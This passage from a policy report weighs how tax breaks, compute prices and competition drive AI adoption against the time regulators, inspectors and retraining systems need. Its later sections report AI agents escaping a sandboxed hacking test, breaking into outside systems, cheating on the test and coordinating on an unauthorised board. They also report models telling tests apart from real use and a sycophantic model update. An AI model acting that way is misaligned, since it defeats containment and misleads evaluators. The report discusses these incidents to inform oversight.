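The rate on ready-made software fell sharply, but only to the level that already applied to staff training. The large subsidy for research doesn't favour machines over people either, because much research spending goes on salaries, including programmers' salaries.

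The Congressional Research Service expects the faster write-offs to raise business investment by about 1.4 percent. Brosy's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* cites a similar Tax Policy Center estimate of 1.5 percent more investment by 2035, which includes the effect of looser limits on deducting interest. Over ten years the equipment write-off will cost the government about $363 billion and the research write-off $141 billion.

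Private investment in American AI rose 162 percent, from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, according to Stanford figures cited in Esposito and Zhang. Even if AI investment responded ten times as strongly to the law as other investment, the law would explain only 14 percentage points of that increase.

The full write-off has still been valuable to the companies that build data centres. Quartz reports that servers, networking equipment and cooling systems all qualify, and President Trump called it "the most important thing in the whole tax cut" in a speech on AI policy. *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026), from ITEP, a research group critical of the law, attributes $75 billion of the 2025 savings to Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, and the rest to JPMorgan Chase. That total covers every federal income tax break, including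 those that predate the law. About $13.8 billion of the savings at four technology companies came from research write-offs that ITEP describes as effectively retroactive. Those write-offs can't have encouraged spending that had already happened, but they do leave the companies with more cash for new data centres.

Most firms that use AI don't own the servers. They pay monthly or by usage, and could already deduct those payments immediately, as they do wages. The 2025 tax law can help them only if data centre owners pass on their savings in lower prices. Employers also pay payroll tax on wages but not on software, which gives them some reason to automate, but that was true long before 2025.

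### Whether tax breaks replace workers

A long-standing tax advantage for machines can still affect how much firms automate, even if it doesn't explain when they start. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that American taxes took 25.5 to 33.5 percent of the return to labour. For software and equipment, the rate fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the tax reform of 2017. About half of the fall came from more generous write-offs.

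Acemoglu and colleagues argue that taxing labour more heavily than machines leads firms to automate too much. Suppose a task costs an employer $100 when a person does it, including $30 of tax, and $95 when a machine does it, including $3 of tax. The employer saves $5 by automating, but the government loses $27 unless the worker finds another job. Without taxes, the person would cost $70 and the machine $92, so the employer would keep the person. Acemoglu and colleagues use the term "so-so automation" for machines that are only slightly better than the workers they replace. In their model, the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital. Moving to those rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 percent and raise employment by 4 percent.

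Evidence from factories suggests the opposite. In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021) studied an earlier version of the equipment write-off, which Congress introduced in 2001. Using records from 1997 to 2011, they compared the third of American factories that gained most from it with the rest. By 2011, the factories that gained most had 7.8 percent more capital and 9.5 percent more employees than they would otherwise have had. Cheaper equipment had lowered their costs, so they produced more and needed more workers as well as more equipment.

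The effect differed by type of worker, which matters for AI. Curtis and colleagues estimate that growth in output alone would have raised employment by about 10 percent. The number of production workers rose by 11.5 percent, so new equipment seems to have made them more useful. The number of other staff, including office workers, rose by only 8.1 percent, which suggests that equipment replaced a few of them. Average pay and productivity did not rise.

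Tuzel and Zhang (2021), in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine‐Task Jobs*, found a clearer split when American states adopted the federal write-off. Eligible firms immediately bought equipment and hired skilled employees, then cut routine jobs over the next two years. The net effect on employment was too small to distinguish from zero. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, also cites an evaluation of South Korea's policy on tax credits for automation, which suggested that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

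The results from actual firms deserve more weight than the model's, but they cover all kinds of equipment, most of which is not meant to replace workers. A tax break on software that does office work could well have effects closer to those Acemoglu and colleagues describe, though nobody has yet tested this for AI.

### Public computers, investors' money and falling prices

Governments also pay for computing directly. Since 2024, the American government has given researchers access to AI computing through a pilot programme, and India rents AI chips to companies and researchers at subsidised rates. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the European Union plans seven large computing centres for about €30 billion. These programmes mainly help people who develop AI, and the European centres are still plans, so they can't explain why an American insurer or law firm adopted AI.

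Private investors have put in far more. By early 2026 AI developers had announced data centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. If investors accept losses while a company wins customers, those customers pay less than the service costs to provide. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it so much. For the buyer this works like a public subsidy, but it lasts only as long as investors will wait for a profit.

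The cost of running the models has also fallen quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. This 750-fold fall was much faster than Epoch's average, so it may not be typical.

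Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour, and each hour of work that AI replaces needs 0.3 hours of human checking. Under Esposito and Zhang's condition, the firm can spend up to 70 percent of the hourly wage, or $28, on computing for each hour replaced.

| Situation | Computing cost per hour replaced ($) | Most the firm can afford ($) | Does AI pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 280.00 | 28.00 | No |
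| Labour shortage: wages rise by 10 percent | 280.00 | 30.80 | No |
| Capital subsidy: the state pays a quarter | 210.00 | 28.00 | No |
| One year of falling prices at Epoch's rate | 21.54 | 28.00 | Yes |
| The same, and wages fall by 10 percent | 21.54 | 25.20 | Yes |

The last row shows why the brake San describes may be weak now. Wages would have to fall by more than 23 percent in a year to offset the drop in price.

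After a second year at the same rate, computing would cost $1.66 and checking $12, so making computing even cheaper would save the firm little. The firm would save much more with a model that made fewer mistakes and needed less checking.

Firms that always use the newest model save less than Epoch's figure suggests, because the estimate tracks the price of a fixed level of ability. Computing could also become more expensive as demand from firms grows, as it does in Esposito and Zhang's model. Some components already cost more. The research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the world's memory-chip capacity, and it expects this to help push smartphone prices up by 29 percent in 2026, Android Authority reported in December.

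### Fear of falling behind

Many executives say they invest in AI because they are afraid not to. In early 2025 IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives, and 64 percent agreed that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits, though the question did not mention AI specifically. They also said that only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. IBM sells AI services and has an interest in such findings, but these answers are embarrassing for chief executives to give, which makes them more believable.

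Most firms in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI, but nine in ten executives had seen no effect on productivity. Fear of rivals would explain why firms adopted it without clear returns, but so would low prices. An office that pays $20 a month to let someone try a chatbot has little to lose, so it can do this without pressure from competitors. Fear of rivals is a better explanation for large commitments.

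The largest examples come from the companies that build AI. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than that of investing too much. In terms of the adoption condition, he thought the value of waiting, V, was negative. Among companies that use AI, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shop provider Shopify, warned employees in an April 2025 memo that standing still would be slow-motion failure, and said they must show why AI could not do the work before asking for more staff.

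Such statements are weak evidence by themselves. Executives know that investors like to hear about AI, and a company cutting costs for other reasons may prefer to talk about technology. It would be more convincing to compare firms that face strong competition from users of AI with similar firms that don't. Economists have done this for Chinese imports, but no such comparison is available yet for AI.

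There is some evidence that these rivals exist. Esposito and Zhang cite two 2026 studies of how many new firms started after ChatGPT's release. Marchesi and Tang found that the number rose by more than 10 percent in industries where AI can help with starting a business. Bena, Bian and Giannetti found an increase of about 20 percent in industries more exposed to AI, and the new firms tended to be smaller. Established firms may therefore be right to worry about competitors they haven't heard of, though neither study shows that they adopted AI in response.

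Competition might also push firms to automate further than is good for them as a group. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, while the worker's lost spending hurts all the firms that would have sold something to that worker. Here is a simplified version. A firm saves $10,000 by automating a job, and the displaced worker then spends $30,000 less, spread evenly over *N* firms. Automating pays for the firm if

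10,000 > 30,000 / *N*

If there are two firms and one automates, it saves $10,000 but each firm loses $15,000 in sales, so automating doesn't pay. With ten firms, the one that automates loses only $3,000 in sales and comes out $7,000 ahead. But if all ten automate, each saves $10,000 and loses $30,000 in sales.

A charge for each automated task could change the decision to automate, but a tax on profits would not, because it reduces the saving and the loss by the same proportion. The argument depends on displaced workers staying poorer, so it is weaker if they soon find other jobs. The studies of total employment have found little sign of lost income so far.

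General Motors correctly saw Japanese carmakers as a threat but misunderstood why, so it spent heavily on the wrong machines. Executives who invest in AI before they understand its benefits could repeat that mistake, though they can usually cancel a subscription, whereas GM had to keep paying for its robots.

Governments worry about falling behind too, but their rivalry has mixed effects on adoption. It encourages public spending, such as on Europe's computing centres, but also leads to restrictions. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers have released capable models that anyone can download. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted such models because they are cheap and easy to adapt,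 and two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives want to bar them from federal contract work, as The Record reported in November.

### A tool that changes within months

Electric motors and computers also got cheaper as they spread and found uses in almost every industry, but according to Epoch AI, no other transformative technology has fallen in price as fast as AI. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task.

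The tools' capabilities are changing just as quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. Newer models have gone well beyond that. The improvement has been uneven, and at the time of the report leading systems could still fail at simple tasks such as counting the objects in a picture.

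Each of the earlier triggers acted mainly on one industry, because an improvement such as a better tomato harvester was of no use to a telephone company. A better AI model can change the costs of medical reports, customer service and programming on the day it is released. Unrelated firms might then start to automate within the same few months, even without a shortage, failure or subsidy. The change would still be spread out over time, because some firms would need more reorganisation than others.

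Rapid improvement used to be a reason to delay buying a machine, as it was for farmers considering a tractor. A firm that rents AI by the month has less reason to wait, because it owns no machine that can lose resale value. But it can still lose what it spent on reorganising. If a company takes a year to train its staff and build checks around one model's typical mistakes, it will probably be using a different model by the time it finishes, one that makes different mistakes.

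## How the speed of adoption changes the time available for oversight

Regulators, like firms, may find that AI has changed by the time their checks are ready. Writing a rule, agreeing on tests and hiring inspectors takes years, and people keep adopting the technology in the meantime.

### Turning speed into time

Levy Yeyati's two adoption paths, with 10-to-90 times of 14.6 and 4.4 years, show how much the speed matters. Suppose officials start work on a rule when 10 percent of eventual users have adopted a technology, and the rule takes *L* years. If adoption follows a logistic curve with growth rate *g*, then

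share already using it when the rule arrives = 1 / (1 + 9 · e^(−*g* · *L*))

where e is about 2.718. The table gives this share in percent. The middle column uses a growth rate of 0.5 a year, roughly the recent pace among American employers.

| Years the rule takes | 10-to-90 time of 14.6 years | 10-to-90 time of 8.8 years | 10-to-90 time of 4.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 15 | 23 |
| 3 | 21 | 33 | 69 |
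| 5 | 33 | 58 | 94 |
| 7 | 48 | 79 | 99 |

A technology reaches half of its eventual users halfway through its 10-to-90 time, which is 7.3 years after it passes 10 percent on the slow path and 2.2 years after on the fast one. A rule that takes three years from the 10 percent point therefore arrives 4.3 years before the midpoint on the slow path and 0.8 years after it on the fast one. To have the rule in place when only 21 percent of eventual users have the fast technology, officials would have to finish it in about 11 months.

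The share of users indicates how many people and firms will have to change what they do when a rule arrives, and so how hard they are likely to resist it. It is an imperfect measure of danger, because a model that helps someone build a weapon could do great harm with very few users, and millions of people can use a chatbot for recipes without much risk.

### The dilemma Collingridge described

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

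The European Union's AI Act shows how hard it is to act early. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its rules depended on what an AI system was for, so governments and the European Parliament later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. Bengio and colleagues call the current problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act too soon may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

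Fast adoption has an advantage for oversight, because using a system produces evidence of how well it works. The software company Epic made a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Researchers had to compare its warnings with patients' records to discover this, and they could do so only because hospitals were already using the program.

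We can estimate the experience each adoption path provides in user-years, where one user-year is one person or firm using the technology for a year. For every 1,000 eventual users, the fast path provides about 1,070 user-years in the first three years and the slow path about 450. But by the time half of the eventual users have adopted the technology, the fast path has provided about 590 user-years and the slow path about 1,960. Officials therefore learn sooner when adoption is fast, but they know less by the time half of the eventual users depend on the technology.

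Having more users doesn't reveal a harm any sooner if the harm takes a fixed time to appear. If firms hire fewer beginners because AI does the simple work, they may be short of experienced staff ten years later, whether a thousand firms do this or a million.

### The queue for retraining

Workers also need time to adjust, and Levy Yeyati built his model to study what happens when they don't get it. On both of the model's paths, AI eventually takes over work equal to 35 percent of the workforce. A tenth of this has already happened at the start, so another 31.5 percent of workers lose their jobs. Job losses peak at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year on the slow path and 8.75 percent on the fast path.

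These workers need courses, credentials, advice and time to search before they can find other work, and there are only so many teachers and places. Let *U* be the share of the workforce waiting in this queue, and *Z* the largest share that can return to work in a year. Then

share returning to work each year = *Z* · (1 − e^(−1.26 · *U* / *Z*))

The 1.26 figure comes from American training records. It means that a worker would take about nine and a half months on average if there were no queue. In the main version of the model, *Z* is 2.6 percent, just enough to match the slow path's peak.

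| Workers in the queue (percent of workforce) | Returning to work each year (percent of workforce) | Average wait at that rate (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 25 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 46 |

When the queue doubles from 5 to 10 percent of the workforce, the number of people who get through it each year barely rises. Some leave the labour force for good, for example by claiming disability insurance or retiring early. Those who get through enter the same occupations at about the same time, which lowers wages there and gives others less reason to keep waiting.

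In Levy Yeyati's model, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force rises from 8 percent on the slow path to 26 percent on the fast one. As a share of the whole workforce, the increase is from about 2.5 to 8.2 percent. Only the 26 percent is a prediction, because he set up the model to reproduce the 8 percent he found in a 2024 survey of displaced workers.

He weighs this loss against the benefit of having the technology sooner. The faster path produces more in total only if full adoption raises labour productivity by at least 12.0 percent from its starting level. The break-even gain falls to 7.2 percent if we also count the value of free time to people who have stopped working, which he puts at 58 percent of their potential earnings. He compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of AI's effect, which are 1.4, 4.1 and 9.4 percent. Only the highest estimate would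 justify the faster path, and only if the value of free time is included.

Firms have little reason to take the queue into account. Each extra worker displaced at the slow path's peak costs society about 2.5 years of average earnings. Slightly more than half of this cost falls on other people in the queue, who have to wait longer. For a worker displaced five years later, the cost to others is only about a third as large. A firm that could wait five years might therefore spare other workers much of this cost, but it would get nothing for doing so.

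The results depend heavily on figures that nobody has measured. With twice the retraining capacity, the 7.2 percent threshold falls to 3.4 percent, and with half the capacity it rises to 9.0 percent. If AI eventually takes over 25 percent of work instead of 35 percent, the threshold is 3.8 percent. The model also treats every automated job as a displaced worker, but employers can often cut jobs by not replacing people who leave, as AT&T did with many of its operators. Studies of total employment have so far found little sign of a wave of displacement. The model is more useful for explaining why speed matters than for forecasting.

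### Whether inspectors would have a queue too

Levy Yeyati does not apply his model to oversight, but it seems reasonable to infer that the people who check AI systems could face a similar queue, since they are also scarce and take a long time to train.

Suppose 1,000 organisations will eventually use AI for risky work, 100 already do, and each new adopter needs an inspection. Inspectors can handle 75 a year. If adoption never exceeds that rate, no backlog forms. If adoption is faster, reaching 250 organisations a year at its peak, the backlog grows to about 470 after four and a half years and is not cleared until 12 years from the start.

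The inspectors' queue would be worse than a queue of displaced workers in one respect, because AI systems usually keep operating while they wait, and could do harm, unless the law requires approval first. Inspections may also be getting slower. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which makes safety test results less reliable.

Oversight of AI should be better in another respect, because thousands of organisations may use the same model and evaluators can test it once for all of them. The number of inspections then depends on the number of different models and uses. But a single test can't cover everything, because each organisation connects the model to its own records and gives it different powers. Certification of hospital record systems had the same weakness.

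### Timetables in late 2026

The timetable for the EU's AI Act has already slipped. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026. A developer that follows such standards can presume that it complies with the law. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

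Most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Garrigues, an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only gained time. She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and she faults legislators for not using the amendment to fix this.

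The main federal measure in the United States is a set of promises called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. In December, the companies agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies' internal controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

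| Measure | Legally binding | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Applied from August 2025, enforced from August 2026 |
| White House accord: internal safety team, outside auditor and a plan for technical controls | No | 31 December 2026 |
| White House accord: minimum internal standards for those controls | No | 31 January 2027 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses listed in the act | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
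| EU rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Yes | 2 August 2028 |

The accord is much faster than the European law, with a deadline for hiring an auditor only three months after signing. But as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have also said only that they will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

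Congress has been slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations for checks.

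The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Outside investigators have worked inside an AI company before, but only briefly and with the company's agreement. Most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in January 2027 and American employers kept adopting AI at their recent pace, the share using AI would rise from about 26 to 43 percent over those 18 months. This projection assumes that all employers eventually use AI. Capabilities could change even more, judging by the past year's jump in scores on the Remote Labor Index.

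### A failure that developed within hours

A failure can develop much faster than any of these measures, as an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows. The company was testing the hacking ability of AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and attacked some of OpenAI's own research systems.

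*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did. Two of the investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents developed a way to cheat on the test. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July.

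The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the incident ended. That was quick compared with regulators, who took almost five months to publish their full account of the 2010 stock market crash. But the investigation was deliberately limited. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation, which would also trace the causes back to the model's training, could take weeks or months.

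There had been earlier signs. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first unexpected communication between agents to May and an outage the agents caused to early July. OpenAI concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. Those safeguards weren't running during the test because OpenAI had turned some off to measure what the models could really do.

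This incident took place during one company's internal testing, and rapid adoption did not cause it. It matters for oversight because only an automatic safeguard could have stopped it in its first hours. A person who reads a report six weeks later can help prevent the next failure.

### How easily a provider can withdraw a model

AI companies can change their products after people have adopted them, which is one reason to worry less about speed. The makers of the first tomato harvesters had to haul nearly every machine back to a workshop for repairs, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for every customer at once. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, days after releasing it. If AI always stays this easy to correct, even when everyone uses it, Collingridge's dilemma is much less of a problem.

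A widely used AI model can be hard to correct or withdraw. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded to their own computers. A central provider can correct a model for every customer at once, but it can spread a new fault just as quickly. Customers may also not want the change. When OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, in August 2025, so many users complained that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. A hospital or bank that had organised its work around a model would have more to lose than people who liked a chatbot, so a regulator might hesitate to shut the model down.

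### The case that AI will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will move fast enough to create these problems. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that its transformative effects will take decades, as electricity's did. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains their reasoning. Developers invent a method and build products with it, people adopt the products, and then organisations and laws change to suit them. The earlier steps depend on lessons from the later ones, so the pace of real-world use limits the pace of progress. Self-driving cars, for example, took decades to develop because engineers had to test each improvement on real roads.

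They also point out that counting users exaggerates adoption, because generative AI helped with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of American work hours in August 2024. The more recent figure of 6.3 percent is still small. But Second Thoughts notes that AI might adapt itself to existing jobs, so organisations would have less to change. Cautious firms might also lose business to less careful rivals.

The recent pace of adoption among American employers falls between Levy Yeyati's slow and fast paths. But using AI for something is a much smaller step than reorganising a business around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on reorganisation.

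Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly on average, regulators may have little time in some fields. Medicine will probably adopt AI slowly because it already has strict safety rules. Fields with few rules can adopt it quickly, and they are also where new oversight is most needed. Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast partly on safety concerns and regulation, and they recommend policies that keep people in control. A government that relaxed its rules because AI was spreading slowly might cause it to spread faster.

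### Buying time or checking faster

Governments can slow adoption or speed up their own work. In the formula for the share of eventual users who have already adopted the technology when a rule takes effect, the growth rate *g* and the delay *L* appear only as a product, so halving either has the same effect. On the fast path, that share is 69 percent for a rule that takes three years. It would be 33 percent if adoption grew half as fast, or if officials finished in 18 months.

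The same is true of the inspectors' backlog. If adoption grew half as fast, or if there were twice as many inspectors, the backlog would peak at about 185 organisations instead of 470.

Slower adoption delays the benefits as well as the harm. Compared with the faster of Levy Yeyati's two paths, the slower one loses the equivalent of about six years of the technology's full benefit. If that benefit is 7.2 percent of annual output, the loss is about 43 percent of one year's output, before any discount for gains that arrive later. Some patients could get medical treatment too late. The other remedy, hiring more inspectors, also costs money, but almost certainly far less than this.

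Checking faster has limits too. Officials who rush may write a bad rule, evaluators take years to train, and only more time can help with harms that nobody can test for in advance. The SAFE AI Act would let the government gain time by limiting how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and requiring them to keep a set level of human oversight. These limits would be selective, directly affecting a few developers and leaving everyone else free to adopt existing models.

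Extra time helps only if someone uses it. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the standards were late, so the delay will have been worthwhile if the standards are ready by December 2027. In Levy Yeyati's model, the timing of extra retraining capacity also matters. Doubling capacity from the start cuts the break-even gain from 7.2 to 3.4 percent, while expanding capacity by 5 percent a year cuts it only to 6.5 percent.

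Preparation can shorten the delay without rushing anyone. After the 2010 crash, exchanges introduced trading halts within weeks by using systems they already had. American hospitals had to buy certified software before they could claim their subsidy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend deciding in advance which events should make governments reconsider their plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects without help. They also warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy before 2030. They want continuous monitoring and more evaluators who don't work for the AI companies, because the leading tests of AI ability often become too easy within two years.

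Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order a company to halt a dangerous model almost as soon as the act passed, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. Until then, the government would have to rely largely on existing tests and on the companies to learn which models were dangerous.
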